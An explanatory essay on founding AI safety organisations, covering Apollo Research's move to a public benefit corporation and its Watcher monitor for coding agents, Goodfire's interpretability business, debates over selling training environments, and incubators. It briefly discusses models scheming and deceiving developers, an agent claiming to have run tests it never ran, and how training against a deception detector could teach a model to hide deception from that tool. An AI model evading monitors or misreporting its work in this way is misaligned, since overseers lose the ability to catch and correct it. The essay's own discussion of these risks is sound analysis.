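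In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced its change from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation (PBC), saying that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, so the nonprofit was paid for what its donors had funded. Fifty Years, a venture capital firm, led the first investment round.

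Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Apollo will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. Mission directors could warn the public or resign, but they couldn't outvote the other directors.

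Apollo's main product, Watcher, monitors coding agents. It can block an action or steer the agent back to its task, and it lets security staff analyse past sessions. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) also reports that evaluating current models became Apollo's second research priority, behind finding out whether and how future models will come to scheme. In November, Apollo described a pilot in which six evaluators would spend four months examining OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models.

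In 2023, Apollo wrote that it was wary of the incentives that come with selling audits, and that it would ideally rely on philanthropic or public money. That worry still applies, because a company that both evaluates AI developers and sells monitoring software would find it awkward to publish a damning report about a large customer. Apollo has published rules on conflicts of interest. Its research and governance teams are still growing, so the software doesn't seem to have displaced their work, but Apollo has been a company for less than a year.

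### Goodfire

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has raised money from investors since the beginning. It was already a public benefit corporation when it announced $7 million of seed funding in August 2024. Two of its three founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, had built a recruiting start-up together, and the third, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. Together, the founders had experience of both running a company and doing interpretability research.

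Less than a year after its founding, Goodfire raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026, it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners. Goodfire also found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the internals of a biological model.

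Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation affects which customers it needs. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* puts the price of the company's research platform at $1,000 a month. If investors expect yearly sales of a tenth of the valuation, or $125 million, Goodfire would need more than 10,000 subscriptions, several times the number of people working in AI safety. Most of its income would have to come from people who want better models for reasons other than safety.

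Goodfire's first products were for understanding and editing finished models. It now puts more effort into training, and says it has used interpretability to halve the rate at which one language model made things up. Some safety researchers worry about using interpretability in training. If a tool flags signs of deception in a model's internals, and a developer rewards the model when the tool flags nothing, the model might become more honest. But it might instead learn to represent deception in a way the tool can't detect, and the developer could then no longer use the tool to find the problem.

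Critics would keep interpretability tools out of training and use them only as an independent check. Goodfire replies that developers currently see too little of what a model is learning during training, and that they need to know while they can still change it. Both could be right if developers used some tools in training and reserved others for checking, but a company that sells training tools has a financial reason to underestimate the danger of using them.

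Goodfire still does basic research. In October 2026, its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that single neurons in AI models are easier to understand than people had thought. In 2023, he interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. After studying a random sample of 500 with modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of them have one main meaning. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda doubts that interpreting single neurons could ever guarantee a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron might do something else in combination with others.

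### Kidd's case for more founders

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that the field gives founders too little credit compared with researchers and well-known writers. He wrote that mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, and fellow applications even faster, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. He concluded that the field lacks people to start research groups and training programmes.

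Kidd thinks several things discourage would-be founders. Research jobs often bring more status, better pay and easier access to advisers. Funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. The sceptical, cautious people who worry most about AI also tend not to enjoy launching companies. He admits that he has less evidence than he would like and, as a founder himself, a conflict of interest.

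Kidd's growth figures do point to a gap. At 1.25 times a year, the number of researchers would be about six times as large after eight years, well short of the 10- to 100-fold growth he discusses. Tenfold growth in that time would take about 1.33 times a year. But applications measure interest, and many applicants wouldn't be good mentors or researchers.

New organisations don't solve the shortage of supervisors unless they bring new supervisors into the field. Suppose a senior researcher who supervises three people at a large nonprofit leaves to found a group, where they supervise two and spend the rest of the week raising money. The field then has one more organisation but supervises one fewer person. It gains more if the founder is an experienced engineering manager from outside the field who runs the team so that a researcher doesn't have to.

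Another argument for founding is its counterfactual impact. If an engineer turns down a job, someone else can usually fill it, but an organisation may never exist without its founder. This argument is strong when the idea is unusual, but much weaker when other teams are raising money for the same idea or when the new organisation recruits mostly people who already had useful safety jobs.

### Selling training environments

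Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure also wants more organisations, but only from founders with their own strategy. He thinks young people who are simply encouraged to start something in AI safety will by default end up selling vaguely safety-related training environments to large AI companies. He guesses this would make things worse.

A training environment is a simulated workplace with a scoring system. For example, a developer puts a model in a copy of a codebase and asks it to fix a bug. A program runs hidden tests on the result, and the developer uses the score as a reward in training. An evaluation has almost the same parts, but nobody trains on the score. So an engineer who has built 200 tasks to measure how well agents work has also built something an AI company may want to buy, probably for far more than a nonprofit could pay for the evaluation.

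Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years.

Fortune (2026) reports that Deeptune raised $43 million in March to build environments that imitate the work of accountants, customer support staff and engineers. Fleet, which sells similar products, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million, according to Palazzolo in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*. These figures show that the financial temptation is real, but not that people from AI safety are giving in to it.

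Mechanize is the best-known case. Its chief executive, Tamay Besiroglu, earlier co-founded Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and has received philanthropic money. Mechanize sells environments for software engineering to leading AI companies, and its long-term aim is to automate all valuable work. It raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. According to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), Google was negotiating a deal in August 2026 worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, though the terms could still change. Mechanize has about 35 employees, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), so the price would be about $43 million per employee.

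Some effective altruists saw Mechanize as a betrayal of the people who had funded Epoch. One of Mechanize's founders replied that none of that money had gone into the company, that it didn't plan to make substantial use of Epoch's data or tools, and that he still considered himself an effective altruist. He had also spent years arguing openly against slowing AI down. Critics said the episode would still make donors more nervous about funding forecasters who disagree with them.

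Habryka worries about the founder who wants to reduce risk but takes the first large contract because payroll is due. A written rule about what the company won't sell, agreed with investors before the first sale, would help that founder more than good intentions would. Mechanize is an odd example of this worry, because its founders had a clear strategy and disagreed with Habryka about what would be good for the world.

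In the debate over whether selling training environments is harmful, one participant argued that training today's models to lie less and respect security rules reduces risk, but that people who know AI safety very well could do more good elsewhere. This is a reasonable defence of selling an environment that penalises an agent for claiming to have run tests it never ran, but it doesn't apply to one that only makes the agent better at coding.

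### How much experience founders need

Other critics advise people to found an organisation only after gaining experience in the field. A junior researcher can ask a mentor whether an experiment is worth running, but a founder has to make such judgments every week and may never find out which were wrong. A safety nonprofit has no customers who would leave if its work were bad. Its feedback comes mainly from funders, AI companies and friends, who may like a project for reasons unrelated to whether it reduces risk.

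The same critics don't object to an outsider founding an organisation with an experienced partner. One of them struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one very experienced and capable co-founder. Goodfire fits this pattern. Apollo is a less clear example, since Hobbhahn had been a MATS fellow only months earlier, but its first eight members had done technical alignment research and agreed on a fairly specific plan. People remember the organisations that succeeded, so these examples don't show how many experienced teams failed.

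Kidd agrees that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, and that people who start research groups should often lead research themselves. He doesn't think founders need to publish original research or write on forums first. He is probably right about someone starting a training programme or a software service for researchers, but an engineer who can't tell whether an interpretability result is sound shouldn't found an interpretability group alone.

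Inexperience matters more if an organisation can do serious harm. Suppose a venture investor puts $1 million into each of ten companies. Nine fail and one returns $30 million, so the investor makes $20 million. Now suppose a donor funds ten safety organisations with the same costs and the same one success, but one of the other nine speeds up dangerous research and does $40 million of damage. The donor's portfolio has done more harm than good. An investor can ignore that kind of damage because they can't lose more than they put in.

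Kidd thinks few safety start-ups could do that much harm, because so many people are already working to make AI more capable. His exceptions are new frontier AI companies, badly run advocacy groups and perhaps companies like Mechanize. His view seems right for most small research groups, but founders who plan to sell anything that improves models should assume they are among the exceptions.

### Ideas that investors will fund

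It is very difficult to find an idea that both attracts venture capital and reduces the most serious risks, according to another reply to Kidd. A founder who starts by asking what investors want may come up with something that sounds good but achieves little.

Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, is more hopeful. He runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in for-profit safety companies and also backed Apollo. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares the field to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets other companies do business online. One of his investments, Lucid Computing, provides cryptographic evidence of where an AI model is running. Another, the AI Underwriting Company, develops insurance standards for AI agents.

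Lucid's product is a good example of a fundable idea that is also useful. Businesses may want to prove where their data is processed, and governments could use similar technology to enforce chip controls. But even Ralston, who earns money if people start such companies, doubts that purely profit-driven solutions will deal with misaligned systems or mass surveillance.

Founders can test an idea by imagining that the product sells well for five years and asking which risk has gone down. A company that makes agents safe enough for banks may have reduced ordinary accidents and sped up the adoption of agents without affecting whether a much more capable model would deceive its developers. An engineer whose idea fails this test should look for philanthropic money instead of adjusting the idea until investors like it.

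### A fifth evaluation company

Kidd suggests circulating a one-page pitch, asking for feedback and applying to incubators. Some people who share his enthusiasm for building things think this advice leads to copies of existing organisations, because asking around won't reveal a problem that everyone has overlooked. They would like founders to take up work that no existing group can do, instead of starting another evaluation company or interpretability lab.

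Kidd says there were only three or four decent-sized organisations evaluating AI for safety, which is very few for models that change constantly and could fail in many ways. A new one could specialise in biological weapons, manipulation or how AI systems coordinate with one another. He also says that many founders and funders have lists of things they want someone to build.

Apollo's pilot supports his claim about how much work is available. At six evaluators per company, covering four companies would take 24, not counting anyone who tests models for biological or cyber risks. But Apollo or METR could hire those people, and would already have the contracts, security and access that a new group might spend a year obtaining. Another evaluation company is worth founding if it would test something the existing ones can't or won't, or if they all depend too much on the same customers.

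An engineer can find out whether a new organisation makes sense by describing the idea to the three teams doing the most similar work and asking why they aren't pursuing it. If a team tried it and got meaningless results, that is a reason to stop, or at least to understand what went wrong. If a team would love to do it but has nobody to run it, they may want to hire the engineer. If the teams think the problem is unimportant and the engineer can explain why they are wrong, that may be a good reason to found an organisation.

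### Incubators and early money

Kidd recommends several programmes for new founders. Entrepreneur First, which has a track for defensive technology, takes individuals who may not yet have a co-founder or an idea. Y Combinator mostly takes teams that want to build a fast-growing company, and has funded several in AI security and interpretability. In 2022, it set its standard deal at $500,000, of which $125,000 bought 7% of the company and the other $375,000 converted into shares on the terms of a later investment round.

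Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and the incubator at Constellation specialise in AI safety. Kidd credits Halcyon with helping to launch Goodfire, Lucid Computing, the AI Underwriting Company and Transluce, among others. Habryka is much more pessimistic about how useful those organisations will be, and offered to let a trusted panel judge this after five years. Goodfire's valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, not how useful the company will be.

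An incubator can also change an organisation's legal structure. Luthien began as a nonprofit and joined Seldon Lab's second batch, which ran in San Francisco from January to April 2026. It became a public benefit corporation because Seldon required a for-profit structure, because it found grants too slow for the market it wanted to influence, and because the IRS had not yet approved its charitable status. Founders who want to do research without customers should check whether an incubator requires a for-profit structure before applying.

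An incubator's contacts may be worth more than its money. Kidd says he would probably have struggled to grow MATS without the people he met at a workshop that Habryka's organisation hosted in the winter of 2021–22. An engineer who already knows several funders and researchers gains less from an incubator, particularly one that takes shares.

Kidd's list dates from November 2025, so founders need to confirm which programmes are still taking applications. They should also ask for the names of all past participants, including those whose organisations closed, because an incubator's website will naturally feature the successes. Similarly, Kidd's count of 150 organisations doesn't include when they started or how many others shut down, so it can't be used to calculate a yearly founding rate or a survival rate. General start-up figures are a poor substitute, since a nonprofit can survive for years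 on grants without achieving anything.

Founders who don't want investors have more options than Apollo had in 2023. Coefficient Giving is spending far more on AI safety, and MATS now has a track for people starting organisations. Gifts from Anthropic's employees may add much more once they can sell their shares, but hiring staff now on that assumption would be unwise.

### Found, join or wait

Founding an organisation is reasonable when the engineer can describe the problem in a paragraph and explain why existing teams won't solve it. At least one founder should have done enough work in the area to recognise a bad result. The team also needs about a year's funding from someone who won't push it towards a different goal. Before spending that money, the founders should write down what would make them close the organisation. For example, a team building a code monitor might decide to close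 if, after nine months, the monitor catches no more sabotage than a free alternative.

Suppose a backend engineer has built a good test of code monitors during a fellowship. Founding an organisation probably makes sense if two AI companies want to use the test and an experienced control researcher wants to run the project with the engineer. It doesn't make sense if the only encouragement comes from an investor who wants the tests turned into training environments.

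**Joining an early team** is better for an engineer who likes building from nothing but has no unusual view of what the field needs. Apollo's San Francisco office had three people in May 2026 and hoped to have more than ten by the end of the year. Someone who joins that early helps to choose the tools, hire colleagues and deal with the first customers, while a more experienced person sets the research direction. Two useful questions to ask before joining are how many months the team's funding will last and who could force it to change its plans.

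Most engineers new to AI safety are better off working for someone else before founding an organisation. A year is often enough to learn which results people trust and to meet a possible co-founder. They may also find a neglected problem that outsiders can't see, such as a test that every team needs but nobody has time to maintain. Waiting five years is riskier than in an ordinary industry because AI may have taken over much of the research by then. Founding an organisation makes sense after the first year if the engineer still has a specific idea and colleagues would leave their jobs to work on it.
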